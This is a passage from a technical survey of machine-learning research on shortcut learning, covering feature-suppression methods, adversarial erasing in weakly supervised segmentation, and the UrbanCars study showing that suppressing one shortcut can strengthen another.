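Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, explain mathematically why a second model might learn something different. Suppose an input has two coordinates. The first is +2 for class A and −2 for class B. The second is either +1 or −1 for class A and 0 for class B. Either one identifies the class perfectly, but the first needs only one cut-off and the second needs two. They prove that, under certain technical conditions, a very wide network with one hidden layer will rely only on the first coordinate, even if many others would also work.

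Their method finds the main directions in the first network's input weights and subtracts each input's component along them. The second network trains with the usual loss on x − Px, where P is the projection onto those directions. In the example, this sets the first coordinate to zero for both classes, so the second network has to use the other one. Morwani and colleagues prove this for the whole family of datasets they study.

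They also tested the method on Waterbirds, representing each photograph by 2,048 numbers from a pretrained network. A network trained on these numbers based its decision almost entirely on three directions. When they combined those three directions from one photograph with everything else from another, its prediction matched the first photograph's label 91.5% of the time, compared with 91.9% on unmixed inputs. A second network, trained without the three directions, scored 89.9%, close to the first network's 90.3%.

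This doesn't show that the second network used the bird. The accuracy figures weight each group by its share of the training set, where 95% of backgrounds match the bird, so a perfect background detector would score about 95%. Background information could also lie along many of the remaining 2,045 directions.

The mistakes suggest that the two networks were still similar. Morwani and colleagues counted the mistakes that both networks made, as a share of the mistakes of whichever network made fewer. The share was 97% for two independently trained networks and still 85% after projection. They averaged the networks' outputs rather than choosing between them. This made the pair more resistant to random noise in the inputs, but they didn't test whether it also made the pair more resistant to a change of background.

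*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) tests a newer version that repeats the projection over several rounds. On images that pair a digit with a photograph, later networks held considerably more information about the photograph in their middle layers than early ones did. Repeated suppression can evidently reach a feature that networks normally ignore, at least when there are only two features to find. But groups of networks trained this way didn't provide better features for unfamiliar data than groups of independently trained networks.

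### How much the experiments test the loop

The four methods differ a good deal in how many rounds they ran and in how someone arrived at the final model.

| Method | Rounds of suppression | Shortcuts in the data | How the final model was chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find another explanation | Two on the toy images | One known shortcut in Decoy MNIST; two valid rules in the toy images | Expert inspection |
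| MaskTune | One; up to three in the appendix | One; two in the appendix | Fixed recipe |
| Feature sieve | Repeated throughout training | Usually one known shortcut | Validation accuracy |
| Unused directions | One | One known shortcut in Waterbirds | Average of both models |

Most of these datasets have one main shortcut and one intended feature, so a model that can no longer use the shortcut can predict the label from little except the intended feature. Success on them is therefore expected whether suppression uncovers the intended feature or merely promotes the next most useful one. The experiment with two patches partly distinguishes these possibilities, and in it the next feature was another shortcut. Benchmarks with several shortcuts are a harder test.

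The validation data also complicate these results. Tiwari and Shenoy emphasise that they don't specify which attribute is spurious, and this is true during training. For CelebA, however, they tuned the sieve on accuracy averaged over combinations of hair colour and gender, which requires gender labels for the validation images. For NICO, a dataset of animals in different settings, the validation images included settings missing from training. Only the experiments on ImageNet-9 and the stricter version of the activity dataset had no validation images that contradicted the shortcut. In the ImageNet-9 experiments, accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because standard models misclassify them, rose from 24.9% to 40.0%.

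Group labels for the validation images can make a very large difference. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues list CelebA results for Just Train Twice, which retrains a model with more weight on the examples it first got wrong. Its worst-group accuracy was 81.1% with these labels and 40.6% without them, compared with 47.2% for ordinary training. Learning from Failure dropped from 77.2% to 24.4% without the labels. Both methods could produce a good model, but the labels were needed to identify it.

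MaskTune's 78.0% is impressive by comparison, since it used no group labels for training or selection. Its designers did try several masking thresholds, and chose two standard deviations because lower ones removed too much of the image and a higher one removed too little. Choosing a threshold this way provides much less guidance than choosing the model with the best worst-group accuracy.

Researchers still commonly use group labels to select models. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) selects each method's checkpoint by worst-group accuracy, even when the method trains without group labels. Reliable selection also requires enough labelled examples in each group. In the *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, some validation sets had only two images per minority group, so one mistake changed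 a group's accuracy by 50 points, which made model selection unreliable.

### Where the methods stand now

MaskTune still appears in comparisons, but it is no longer among the best methods. *SAGE* (2026) lists these worst-group accuracies, where MetaShift is another image dataset with misleading contexts:

| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds (%) | CelebA (%) | MetaShift (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
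| MaskTune | None | 86.4 | 78.0 | 66.3 |
| DISC | None | 88.7 | – | 73.5 |
| DFR | Validation | 92.9 | 88.3 | 72.8 |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 89.9 | 88.9 | – |

MaskTune scores about 11 points below the best method with group labels on CelebA and 6.5 points below it on Waterbirds. The true gap on Waterbirds may be larger, because MaskTune's figure is identical to the one from the corrected dataset, and the other methods may have used the original images.

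Recent work has mostly tried to locate the favoured feature more precisely or to add information about which features are acceptable. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025) argues that class activation maps can be too diffuse to guide masking. It instead searches for compact regions that change the model's decision and uses them to build new training images.

Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, suppress shortcut regions inside a trained model without retraining it. When they also amplified the regions that support the intended task, performance gaps between subgroups generally shrank. They find both kinds of region by comparing the model with one trained to predict a sensitive attribute, such as a patient's sex, and with another trained to predict the correct label on data balanced for that attribute. Someone therefore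 has to choose the attribute and label it first.

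## Erasing spreads from the object into the background

The first evidence for the second view, that suppressing one feature makes a model switch to another predictive feature, probably another shortcut, also comes from image segmentation. As erasing continues, the classifier's attention tends to spread from the object into the background, which researchers call over-expansion. Wei and colleagues saw this in their fourth round of erasing and could leave that round out. Over-expansion was harder to avoid in later methods, which erase throughout training instead of in separate rounds.

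### Two classifiers for one object

Training several classifiers in turn is slow, so Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Complementary Learning for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, built the erasing into a single network, ACoL. Its early layers turn the image into a grid of features, which two classifiers, A and B, share. Each training step works as follows:

1. Classifier A predicts the label and produces a map for the labelled class.
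2. The method marks every position where the map exceeds a threshold, such as 0.6 of its maximum.
3. It sets the features at those positions to zero and passes the grid to classifier B.
4. Classifier B has to predict the same label from what is left.
5. The errors of both classifiers update the whole network, including the shared layers.

The final map takes the larger of the two classifiers' values at each position. In a photograph of a horse, classifier A highlighted the head and hind legs, and classifier B added the forelegs.

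Zhang and colleagues tested ACoL by drawing a box around the brightest region. They counted an image as an error if the predicted class was wrong or the box overlapped too little with the true one (intersection-over-union of 0.5 or less). The table gives the error on ImageNet for different erasing thresholds, where a lower threshold erases more.

| Threshold (fraction of the map's maximum) | Localisation error (%) |
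|---|---|
| No erasing | 57.2 |
| 0.9 | 55.7 |
| 0.8 | 56.6 |
| 0.7 | 54.6 |
| 0.6 | 54.2 |
| 0.5 | 62.6 |

The best threshold lowered the error by 3 points, but when Choe and colleagues later re-evaluated ACoL, some training runs failed. Erasing slightly more than the best amount was worse than not erasing at all, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to background noise. They could detect this drop only because they had the true bounding boxes. Adding a third classifier, which had to work without anything the first two had found, brought no significant improvement.

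ACoL's attention keeps growing because classifier B gets no signal that the object is gone. Suppose classifier A's map covers an entire train. Classifier B then receives only rails, trees and sky, but the label is still "train". The loss penalises the correct answer, that no train is left, so classifier B learns to treat rails as evidence of a train. *Unlocking the Potential of Ordinary Classifier* (Kweon, Yoon and colleagues, 2021) makes the same criticism. The shared layers probably make this worse. As they become better at representing rails, classifier A may start to respond to rails too. The method then erases the rails, and classifier B has to use regions even further from the train.

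### SeeNet

Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2018) show this in *Self-Erasing Network for Integral Object Attention* with a photograph of a bicycle, where the bright area of the attention map spreads beyond the bicycle as training continues. They also give the example of rails, which a network may classify as "train" once the trains are erased. They don't measure how often this happens, but the example is plausible because Kolesnikov and Lampert had found that rails distract classifiers on the same dataset even without erasing.

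Hou and colleagues note that the spread makes it hard to decide when to stop training. The loss doesn't help much, because classifier B's loss also falls as it gets better at using the background.

Their repair, SeeNet, uses classifier A's map to divide each image into three zones.

| Zone | Value on A's map (fraction of the maximum) | What classifier B receives |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.7 or more | Zeros |
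| Potential | 0.05 to 0.7 | The features unchanged |
| Background | Below 0.05 | The features with their sign reversed |

The features are never negative before the sign is reversed, so reversing it for background features also reverses their effect on the score. Suppose classifier B just multiplied each feature by a weight, and a patch of rails had a feature value of 3 and a weight of 2 for "train". The patch would add 6 to the score for "train" in ACoL but subtract 6 in SeeNet. Classifier B could then raise its score by using the rest of the train and ignoring the rails. The real classifier has several layers, so the effect is less direct.

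SeeNet also has a third branch, which receives only the background features and is trained to predict that no class is present. Its cutoff for background is higher, at 0.375 of the maximum. Rails look similar across photographs, so a network that learns from some images that rails alone are not a train should mistake them for one less often in others.

Hou and colleagues trained a segmentation network on each version's masks and scored it on the PASCAL VOC validation images. ACoL reached an mIoU of 56.1%, and SeeNet 57.3%. A version of SeeNet that set the background features to zero instead of reversing their sign scored 55.8%, so just hiding the background from classifier B didn't help. These differences are small, and each version has only one reported score.

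The scores may understate how far ACoL's attention had spread, because all three versions used a saliency model to make the final masks. For each pixel, Hou and colleagues compared a background score of 1 − D, where D is the pixel's saliency, with an object score equal to the harmonic mean of D and the pixel's attention value. A pixel with a saliency below about 0.41 therefore becomes background however high its attention value is, so ACoL's attention could cover a low-saliency patch of rails without affecting the mask.

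Saliency also accounts for much of SeeNet's final score. After a standard clean-up step, SeeNet reached 61.1%, but an earlier method that combined saliency with plain class activation maps had already reached 58.6%. That method used erasing only to find more salient regions, not to enlarge the class activation maps.

SeeNet therefore gets its information about where an object ends from the saliency model and from the assumption that anything classifier A barely responds to is background. That assumption fails if classifier A already responds to the rails, because they are then in the potential zone, where classifier B can use them. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the first map is essential. For future work, they suggest adding a few pixel-level annotations for each class to show the network where objects end.

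### Penalising large maps

Stammes, Runia and colleagues (2020), in *Find it if You Can*, use no saliency model. They train two separate networks against each other. A localiser produces a map, the method erases the bright region from the image, and an adversary tries to recognise the class from what remains. The localiser's loss is

L = classification loss + α × (adversary's score for the erased class) + β × (average value of the map)

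The second term makes the map grow until the adversary can no longer recognise the class. The third term shrinks the map, because the localiser could otherwise succeed by erasing the whole image.

Stammes and colleagues varied α while keeping β fixed. The table gives averages over six runs on the validation images. Precision is the share of pixels labelled as object that are correct, and recall is the share of the object's pixels that the method finds.

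| α | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | mIoU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.3 | 58.2 | 41.4 |
| 0.01 | 57.8 | 60.9 | 42.5 |
| 0.05 | 54.8 | 68.1 | 43.9 |
| 0.1 | 52.7 | 69.3 | 42.9 |

Precision fell at every step, including those where mIoU rose. Some of the map's growth is therefore outside the object from the start, not only after the classifier has used up the object. A moderate α is worthwhile only because the map gains more of the object than of everything else.

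When Stammes and colleagues added their method to an existing segmentation system, mIoU rose from 60.7% to 62.8%. Scores rose by 10.4 points for cats and 7.4 for birds, but the score for potted plants fell from 37.8% to 15.4%, and chairs, tables and sofas also got worse. The size penalty is the same for every pixel, whether it shows train or rail, so the predicted edge of an object depends on the balance between α and β, which someone has to tune.

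### Keeping the classifier fixed

Kweon and colleagues tested whether erasing needs retraining. They took an ordinary classifier, erased the regions it highlighted, and ran the same classifier again on the erased images. Combining the maps raised mIoU on the training images from 47.8% to 51.3%. The classifier had evidently already learned to recognise the less prominent parts of objects, although its first map barely showed them.

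Finding the next feature doesn't always require retraining, and retraining gives the model a chance to learn new shortcuts. A fixed classifier can still respond to rails after the train is erased if it learned to do so in ordinary training, but it doesn't learn anything new about rails from the erasure.

The full method trains a second network to produce the maps and uses the fixed classifier to check the erased images. In a photograph of a dog on a sofa, the method might erase the sofa. If the classifier still detects a sofa, the map was too small, and the loss makes it grow. If it no longer detects the dog, the map has spread onto the dog, and the loss makes it shrink. This raised mIoU to 56.0%, compared with 53.3% for a version that erased every class at once. When the map-making network checked the erased images itself, mIoU was 47.1%, slightly below the starting point.

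The fixed classifier and the labels of other objects in the image thus determine the object's edge. Unlike in ACoL, the pressure to grow ends when the classifier no longer detects the class. But only 40% of the training images contain more than one class, and the wall behind the sofa has no label, so spreading onto it is barely penalized.

The choice of judge also matters. The supplement to *Unlocking the Potential of Ordinary Classifier* (2021) tries two other classifiers as the judge, with results of 52.4% and 52.3%. Before any erasing, one of them had produced better maps than the original classifier.

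A judge that recognises trains partly by their rails would keep detecting a train until the map covered the rails too. The final scores are consistent with this but don't establish it. Compared with AffinityNet, an earlier method whose refinement step Kweon and colleagues reused, the average score rose from 61.7% to 68.4%, while the train score fell from 68.1% to 60.4%. But the boat score rose by almost 10 points, even though boats have a similar problem with water, and SEAM, which doesn't use erasing, scored even lower on trains, at 58.2%.

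### Erasing once, or adding an image

In *ECS-Net*, Sun, Shi and colleagues (2021) limit the spread by erasing only once. They blur the pixels where the first map exceeds 0.6 and compute a second map from the blurred image. Where the second map exceeds 0.8, they use its predictions as pixel labels to train the network on the original image, ignoring the blurred region and any pixels predicted as background.

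Erasing alone raised the maps' mIoU only from 47.4% to 48.5%, while using the second map as labels raised it to 55.1%. Lowering the cutoff for these labels from 0.8 to 0.6 reduced the mIoU to 53.8% because it admitted more wrong labels. The method therefore relies on a tuned threshold to limit over-expansion, and Sun and colleagues compared the options using the training images' hand-drawn masks.

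In *Knowledge Transfer with Simulated Inter-Image Erasing for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation*, published six years after SeeNet, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2024) write that erasing methods still lack guidelines on when to stop. They place a second photograph next to the first instead of removing part of the first. The second photograph contains prominent objects, which make the network's map of the first fainter. They then train the network to bring the faint map up to the level it reaches when given the first photograph alone. The target is a map of an unaltered image, so this step shouldn't push attention past the object if that map is accurate.

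The training also pulls the stronger map down towards the fainter one. To counter this, Chen and colleagues treat map values of at least 0.3 as object and values of 0.15 or less as background, much like SeeNet's zones. The extra photograph alone raised mIoU from 54.2% to 57.1%, and adding the two thresholds and a loss that separates overlapping classes raised it to 63.8%.

They reached 67.0% by bringing back a milder form of ordinary erasing. Requiring the network to predict the full label from an erased image, as in ACoL, raised the score only from 54.2% to 55.6%. Requiring it only to be as confident as it was about the unerased image gave 58.7%. This supports the explanation that ACoL's growth occurs because the network has to predict the label after the evidence for it is removed, and so finds evidence elsewhere.

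### Where the edge of the object comes from

The repairs all reduce over-expansion, but they use different information to do so.

| Method | What marks the edge of the object | mIoU before (%) | mIoU after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | Low values on the first map; a saliency model | 56.1 | 57.3 |
| Stammes and colleagues | A tuned penalty on the map's size | 60.7 | 62.8 |
| Kweon and colleagues | A fixed classifier; other labelled objects in the image | 47.8 | 56.0 |
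| Sun and colleagues | Tuned thresholds | 47.4 | 55.1 |
| Chen and colleagues | A second image; thresholds on the map | 54.2 | 67.0 |

The first two rows give scores for segmentation networks on validation images, and the others give scores for the maps on training images, so the size of the gains isn't comparable between the two groups.

Kweon and colleagues come closest to finding the object's edge from image labels alone, but in their method the labels help only where two labelled objects meet. The other methods depend on a saliency model or on an assumption about what a low map value or a large map means. These assumptions often raise the average, but they can fail badly for a particular class, as they did for potted plants.

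Over-expansion is good evidence for part of the second view. It shows that a classifier can switch from the intended feature to a shortcut when suppression weakens the intended feature, and that switching helps it fit the training labels. But these methods erase the object deliberately, whereas someone removing a shortcut would try to leave the object intact. Over-expansion therefore doesn't show that the model would switch to a second shortcut while the intended feature was still available.

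### Segmentation with large pretrained models

Researchers were still using erasing in 2024, in Chen and colleagues' method and, for locating objects, in *Improving Weakly-Supervised Object Localization Using Adversarial Erasing and Pseudo Label* (2024). *Region-CAM* (2025) still addresses the original problem, that ordinary activation maps highlight only the most distinctive parts of an object. Its maps score 36.4% on COCO, a larger dataset of everyday scenes, compared with 20.2% for ordinary ones.

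Most recent systems, however, use large pretrained models instead of erasing. *ModuSeg* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes methods based on CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs to match images with text, as a dominant approach. *Weakly Supervised Segmentation as Semantic-Based Regularization* (2026) also reports a surge in such methods.

*DiCLIP* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026), for example, compares CLIP's representation of a class name with that of each image patch. CLIP's attention tends to blur neighbouring regions together, so DiCLIP sharpens it with attention maps from Stable Diffusion, an image generator. It also uses Stable Diffusion to generate pictures of each class, and stores features from both the objects and their backgrounds for comparison. This gives it explicit examples of background, which ACoL lacked.

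Another approach separates finding an object's edges from naming it. The Segment Anything Model (SAM) outlines objects well but doesn't identify them, so *CLIP-Guided SAM* (Jalilian and Bais, 2026) adds category information from CLIP. The pipeline by He and colleagues divides the work similarly. One pretrained model proposes outlines, and another compares each outlined region with a bank of labelled examples and takes a majority vote among the closest matches. Neither this pipeline nor Yang and colleagues' includes an erasing step.

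Chen and Sun found that older methods had plateaued on COCO and that SAM raised scores considerably. In their setup, one model draws a box around the object named in the label, and SAM turns the box into a mask. SAM had learned from more than a billion masks on 11 million images. The improvement therefore came from masks, the kind of information adversarial erasing was meant to do without, although SAM's training masks come from other images and carry no class names.

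Accurate edges don't fully solve the problem of rails, because a model that outlines the train and the rails separately still has to identify which outline is the train. He and colleagues fill their bank of examples using masks that another pretrained model produces for the training images. If those masks often include rails along with the train, the system could outline the rails perfectly and still label them as a train.

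## Suppressing one shortcut can strengthen another

The erasing experiments left open whether a model that loses one shortcut will switch to another while the intended feature is still available. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) tested this in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, using a dataset with two shortcuts. Methods that suppressed one shortcut often left the model more vulnerable to the other.

### UrbanCars

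Each image in their UrbanCars dataset shows a car in the centre against a background, with a second object on the right. The task is to classify the car as urban (such as a sedan or hatchback) or country (such as a truck or van). The background is also either urban (such as an alley) or country (such as a forest road), and so is the second object (such as a fire hydrant or a cow).

In the 8,000 training images, the background and the object each match the car 95% of the time, independently of each other. Both therefore match in 90.25% of images, only the object matches in 4.75%, only the background matches in 4.75%, and neither matches in 0.25%, or 20 images. In the test set, every combination of car, background and object is equally common.

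Li and colleagues report three gaps instead of worst-group accuracy, which would mostly reflect the images where both shortcuts mislead. Each gap is a drop from in-distribution accuracy, which weights the groups by how common they are in training. The background gap is the drop on images where only the background misleads, the object gap is the drop where only the object misleads, and the combined gap is the drop where both do.

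A ResNet-50, a widely used image network, reached 97.6% in-distribution accuracy with standard training. Its accuracy was 15.3 and 11.2 points lower when only one of the two shortcuts was misleading, and 69.2 points lower when both were. It therefore classified only about 28% of the images with two misleading shortcuts correctly, which is worse than guessing, even though the car was clearly visible.

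### Labels for one shortcut

Li and colleagues then tried four methods that use shortcut labels:

- **Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO)** gives more weight during training to whichever group has the highest loss.
- **Domain-independent training** gives each value of the shortcut its own classifier on top of shared features.
- **SUBG** discards training images until all groups are the same size.
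- **DFR** balances the groups in the same way but retrains only the network's last layer.

Each method had labels for only one shortcut, which were used both for training and for deciding when to stop. A negative gap in the table means accuracy was higher than in-distribution accuracy.

| Labels for | Method | Background gap | Object gap | Combined gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | Standard training | 14.6 | 11.3 | 68.5 |
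| Background | Group DRO | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Background | Domain-independent | −2.2 | 27.0 | 25.2 |
| Background | SUBG | −1.3 | 36.4 | 35.8 |
| Background | DFR | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
| Object | Standard training | 15.4 | 11.0 | 68.8 |
| Object | Group DRO | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Object | Domain-independent | 36.1 | −2.8 | 35.8 |
| Object | SUBG | 60.2 | −2.5 | 62.4 |
| Object | DFR | 19.1 | 8.6 | 64.9 |

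With background labels, group DRO reduced the background gap from 14.6 to 4.2 points, but the object gap grew from 11.3 to 26.9. With object labels, the object gap almost disappeared while the background gap doubled. In all eight combinations of method and label, the gap for the labeled shortcut shrank and the gap for the other grew.

Labels for both shortcuts mostly prevented this. With them, the gaps were 10.9, 3.6 and 16.4 points for Group DRO and 2.2, 1.0 and −0.4 points for domain-independent training, although in-distribution accuracy fell to 91.6% and 89.0%, respectively. Ghitu and colleagues, who developed one of the gradient penalties, accept that suppressing only some shortcuts can increase reliance on others. They argue that this happens mainly when people identify the shortcuts, and the results with both labels support their argument.

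### Whether reliance on the other shortcut grew

The object gap can widen even if the model doesn't rely more on the object. As in Alavi's experiment with a watermark, the model may only have lost the matching background that used to offset a misleading object.

As a rough check, the accuracy in each group can be calculated from the published in-distribution accuracy and the three gaps. The model with standard training, in the first row of the table, was right 99.4% of the time when both shortcuts matched, 83.2% when only the background misled, 86.5% when only the object did, and 29.3% when both did. A misleading object therefore lowered accuracy by 12.9 points when the background matched and 53.9 when it didn't, an average of 33.4. For group DRO with background labels, the drops were 28.7 and 52.3 points, an average of 40.5. Reliance on the object rose, but by much less than the object gap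 suggests.

The next table shows the same calculation for the shortcut each method had no labels for. It also shows the average accuracy over the four kinds of image, which is the accuracy a model would have if neither shortcut predicted the label.

| Method | Cost of a misleading object | Average accuracy (%) | Cost of a misleading background (object labels) | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
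| Standard training | 33.4 | 74.6 | 37.4 | 74.2 |
| Group DRO | 40.5 | 74.5 | 43.8 | 74.5 |
| Domain-independent | 27.9 | 82.5 | 38.3 | 77.4 |
| SUBG | 37.7 | 75.4 | 64.2 | 63.9 |
| DFR | 32.0 | 77.2 | 38.5 | 74.7 |

By this measure, group DRO and SUBG increased reliance on the unlabelled shortcut in both settings. DFR hardly changed it, and domain-independent training reduced it in one setting and left it about the same in the other.

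SUBG's jump from 37.4 to 64.2 points is the clearest case of a model switching to another shortcut, but it may be partly due to a lack of data. Balancing the groups leaves only about 800 of the 8,000 images, which may be too few to learn the difference between the cars. DFR, which retrains only the last layer, used equally balanced data and showed no such jump. Li and colleagues conclude that last-layer retraining is more conservative, in that it suppresses the labelled shortcut less well but is less likely to amplify an unlabelled one.

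The methods did improve accuracy on images where both shortcuts mislead in all eight cases, by 2 to 40 points. This fits Alavi's proof that, in a linear model, worst-group accuracy never falls as more shortcuts are suppressed, even though single groups can get worse. But group DRO's average accuracy barely changed in either setting, so it mostly shifted errors from some images to others, and SUBG's average accuracy fell by 10 points when it used object labels. Images where only one particular shortcut misleads are 19 times as common in the training distribution as images where both do. If the model is used on similar data, images from the groups that got worse will be more common than images from the group that improved.

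### Guessing the shortcut from early training

Complete shortcut labels are rare, so some methods try to infer them from a model that has trained only briefly. Just Train Twice reweights the images this first model gets wrong, while EIIL uses the model to sort the images into groups and then applies group DRO. On UrbanCars, the results depended on whether the first model had trained for one epoch (one pass through the data) or two.

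| Method | Epochs of first model | Background gap | Object gap | Combined gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | – | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Just Train Twice | 1 | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
| Just Train Twice | 2 | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |
| EIIL | 1 | 4.2 | 24.7 | 44.9 |
| EIIL | 2 | 21.5 | 6.8 | 49.6 |

Li and colleagues explain this by the order in which the network learns. After one epoch, its predictions matched the background 83% of the time and the object 61% of the time. After two, both figures were about 71%. The images that the first model gets wrong after one epoch are therefore mostly those with a misleading background, so correcting for them suppresses reliance on the background. After two epochs, more of the mistakes involve the object, so the correction suppresses reliance on the object instead.

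Training the first model for 40 to 60 epochs left the gaps close to those of standard training. Adding a second shortcut-detecting network to Learning from Failure, a similar method, didn't help either. All these methods failed even though Li and colleagues used labels for both shortcuts on the validation images to decide when to stop.

Some of the increases are too small to mean much. Just Train Twice widened the object gap by only 2.1 points when its first model was trained for one epoch. *Sebra* (Kappiyath, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) reports standard deviations for the object gap of 5.1 points under standard training and 4.3 under Just Train Twice. Li and colleagues also count an augmentation method as amplifying the background shortcut because its background gap grew from 15.3 to 16.0 points, although its combined gap fell from 69.2 to 19.4. EIIL's 13.5-point increase is much harder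 to dismiss.

### A watermark in ImageNet

Li and colleagues planted both shortcuts in UrbanCars, but they also found one already in ImageNet. Many training images of cartons, which seem to come from online shops, have a Chinese watermark across the middle, while none in the validation set do. To test whether models use the watermark, Li and colleagues built ImageNet-W by adding a transparent one to every validation image. A ResNet-50's accuracy fell by 26.7 points, from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. The average drop across the models they list was 10.7 points.

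The size of the drop depends on the watermark's text. Li and colleagues tried seven watermarks and chose the one with the largest effect, partly because it looked most like those in the training images. With the other six, which were in Chinese and four other languages, the ResNet-50's drop was between 2.7 and 12.3 points.

They then retrained the network's last layer with augmentations aimed at other shortcuts. One changes the texture of the training images by redrawing them in different artistic styles, and the other replaces their backgrounds. Each reduced reliance on the shortcut it targeted, but in both cases the accuracy gain from a watermark on cartons rose from 30 to 36 points, probably because the watermark survives both edits. Redrawing an image keeps the shapes of the watermark's characters and sometimes makes them stand out more, and replacing the background leaves them in place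 because they lie over the carton.

This is weaker evidence than UrbanCars provides. ImageNet has only 50 validation images of cartons, so six points corresponds to three images. Across all classes, the watermark lowered accuracy by 25.9 points after texture augmentation and 25.0 after background augmentation, compared with 25.4 without either.

### An ensemble of last layers

Li and colleagues' own remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, suppresses several known shortcuts together:

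1. For each shortcut, create training images in which an edit breaks its link to the label, for instance by swapping backgrounds between urban and country cars.
2. Train a separate last layer on each kind of edited image and another on the originals, all using the same underlying features.
3. Train one more classifier to recognise which kind of edit, if any, an image contains.
4. For a new image, use that classifier's probabilities to weight the outputs of the last layers.

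The method uses separate layers because edits can conflict. For example, changing the texture can make a watermark more visible. On UrbanCars, the gaps were 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points, and in-distribution accuracy was 96.7%. On ImageNet, the gain on cartons from adding a watermark fell from 30 to 10 points.

The method doesn't need shortcut labels for the training images, but someone has to list the shortcuts and specify how to edit each one. For UrbanCars, it also used outlines of the car and the object to make the edits, and labels for both shortcuts on the validation images to decide when to stop training. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method may amplify shortcuts nobody has listed, and they recommend detecting and interpreting the shortcuts before applying it.

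### Later studies with several shortcuts

Kappiyath and colleagues' method, Sebra, comes closer to the original loop because nobody has to name the shortcuts. It drops an image from training once the model predicts its label confidently. The first images dropped are mostly those where the easiest shortcut works, so the model has to learn another cue from the rest. On UrbanCars, the model learned the background first, then the object, and then the car. Images drop out roughly in order of how strongly shortcuts support their labels. A second model uses this order to learn features that images of the same class share even when their shortcuts differ.

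The resulting gaps were 6.5, 7.8 and 17.3 points, all smaller than with standard training and similar overall to those from group DRO with both sets of labels. Repeated suppression can therefore reduce a model's reliance on two shortcuts, although Kappiyath and colleagues used a small labelled validation set to tune the method. On CelebA, where the task was to detect smiles, the gap for gender fell from 22.7 to 2.2 points while the gap for age rose from 2.0 to 6.9. The standard deviation was about 3 points, so the rise for age is only suggestive.

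Sebra also showed that a car's colour helps to predict its class in UrbanCars. None of the three gaps measures reliance on colour, so a model with small gaps could still be using it.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (*MiMu*, 2025) added watermarks of varying size and position as a second shortcut to photographs whose backgrounds were already one. On altered test images, models trained with only the background shortcut did worst, those trained with only the watermark did better, and those trained with both fell in between. Zhao and colleagues infer that removing a weak shortcut (the watermark) could make a model rely more on a strong one (the background).

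Their method also works without naming the shortcuts. It trains one model with an added penalty for confident mistakes, then trains a second to imitate the first while hiding a random share of the positions the second attends to. Accuracy rose from 77.1% to 80.2% with random backgrounds, from 73.6% to 80.4% with random watermarks, and from 74.2% to 78.7% with both. Most of the gain came from the first model. The second added 0.7 points on random backgrounds but lost 0.4 on random watermarks. None of the nine other methods they compared changed any of these scores by more than 0.6 points, so this test provides little evidence that suppression amplifies other shortcuts.

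Suppressing shortcuts can lower accuracy even when they are named correctly. Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026) found this on UrbanCars in *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, where they trained only a linear classifier on fixed CLIP features. Without suppression, the classifier's accuracy was 38.7% in the worst group, where both shortcuts mislead. PRISM, which asks a language model to name likely shortcuts and removes the corresponding directions from the features, lowered this to 3.2%. Giving PRISM the true shortcuts raised accuracy to 17.7%, still well below the 38.7% without suppression.

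Mertia and colleagues suggest that the classifier switched between shortcuts because the shortcuts' directions overlap, with a cosine similarity of 0.58 (0 would mean no overlap and 1 the same direction). But overall accuracy fell from 81.2% to 67.9%, and accuracy also fell when only one shortcut was misleading. Damage to the features that describe the car, which they also mention, explains these drops better than a switch between shortcuts.

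Mertia and colleagues' alternative uses only class labels and the similarity between images. When CLIP's features for two cars of different classes were unusually similar, the images shared a background or an object in 94.8% of pairs, compared with 18.1% of all pairs from different classes. The method learns a transformation that moves these similar pairs apart and brings dissimilar images of the same class together, which raised accuracy in the worst group to 81.2%. Its thresholds were tuned on held-out images for each dataset, so it still relied on some outside information.

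Similar side effects appear when researchers try to reduce social biases in language models. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, applied four techniques to ten models, targeting one of four kinds of bias at a time. A score that combines coherence with a lack of stereotyping improved significantly for the targeted bias in 20.6% of cases, and worsened significantly for other biases in 31.5% of evaluations. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) reports that training three models against gender bias improved aggregate results but increased bias about physical appearance in ambiguous contexts. Chand and colleagues' results are only loosely comparable to UrbanCars, because their score also falls when a model simply becomes less coherent. Two of their techniques also remove a direction from the activations without retraining, so the model can't learn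 a new shortcut to replace the old one.

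## Training labels cannot say which feature is intended

Li and colleagues could tell that suppression had gone wrong on UrbanCars because they had decided beforehand that the model should use the car rather than the background. The training data doesn't record that decision. In their textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) make the general point that people, not the data, define the task.

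The third view is based on the claim that training labels don't identify the intended feature. If they don't, a loop that uses only the labels can't steer the model toward that feature, and reaches it only when it happens to be the next one the model relies on. Two proofs make this precise, one for parts of an image and one for features in general.

### A duck's feet and the water around them

Choe and colleagues studied the task behind adversarial erasing, which is to mark the parts of an image that belong to an object, given only image labels. They treat an image as a collection of small patches, each showing one recognisable thing, such as a duck's head, a duck's feet, water or sky. They generously assume that the learner has, for every kind of patch, the exact probability that an image containing it is labelled "duck". The learner marks a patch as duck if this probability reaches a threshold.

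Their lemma is that a threshold with no mistakes exists if and only if
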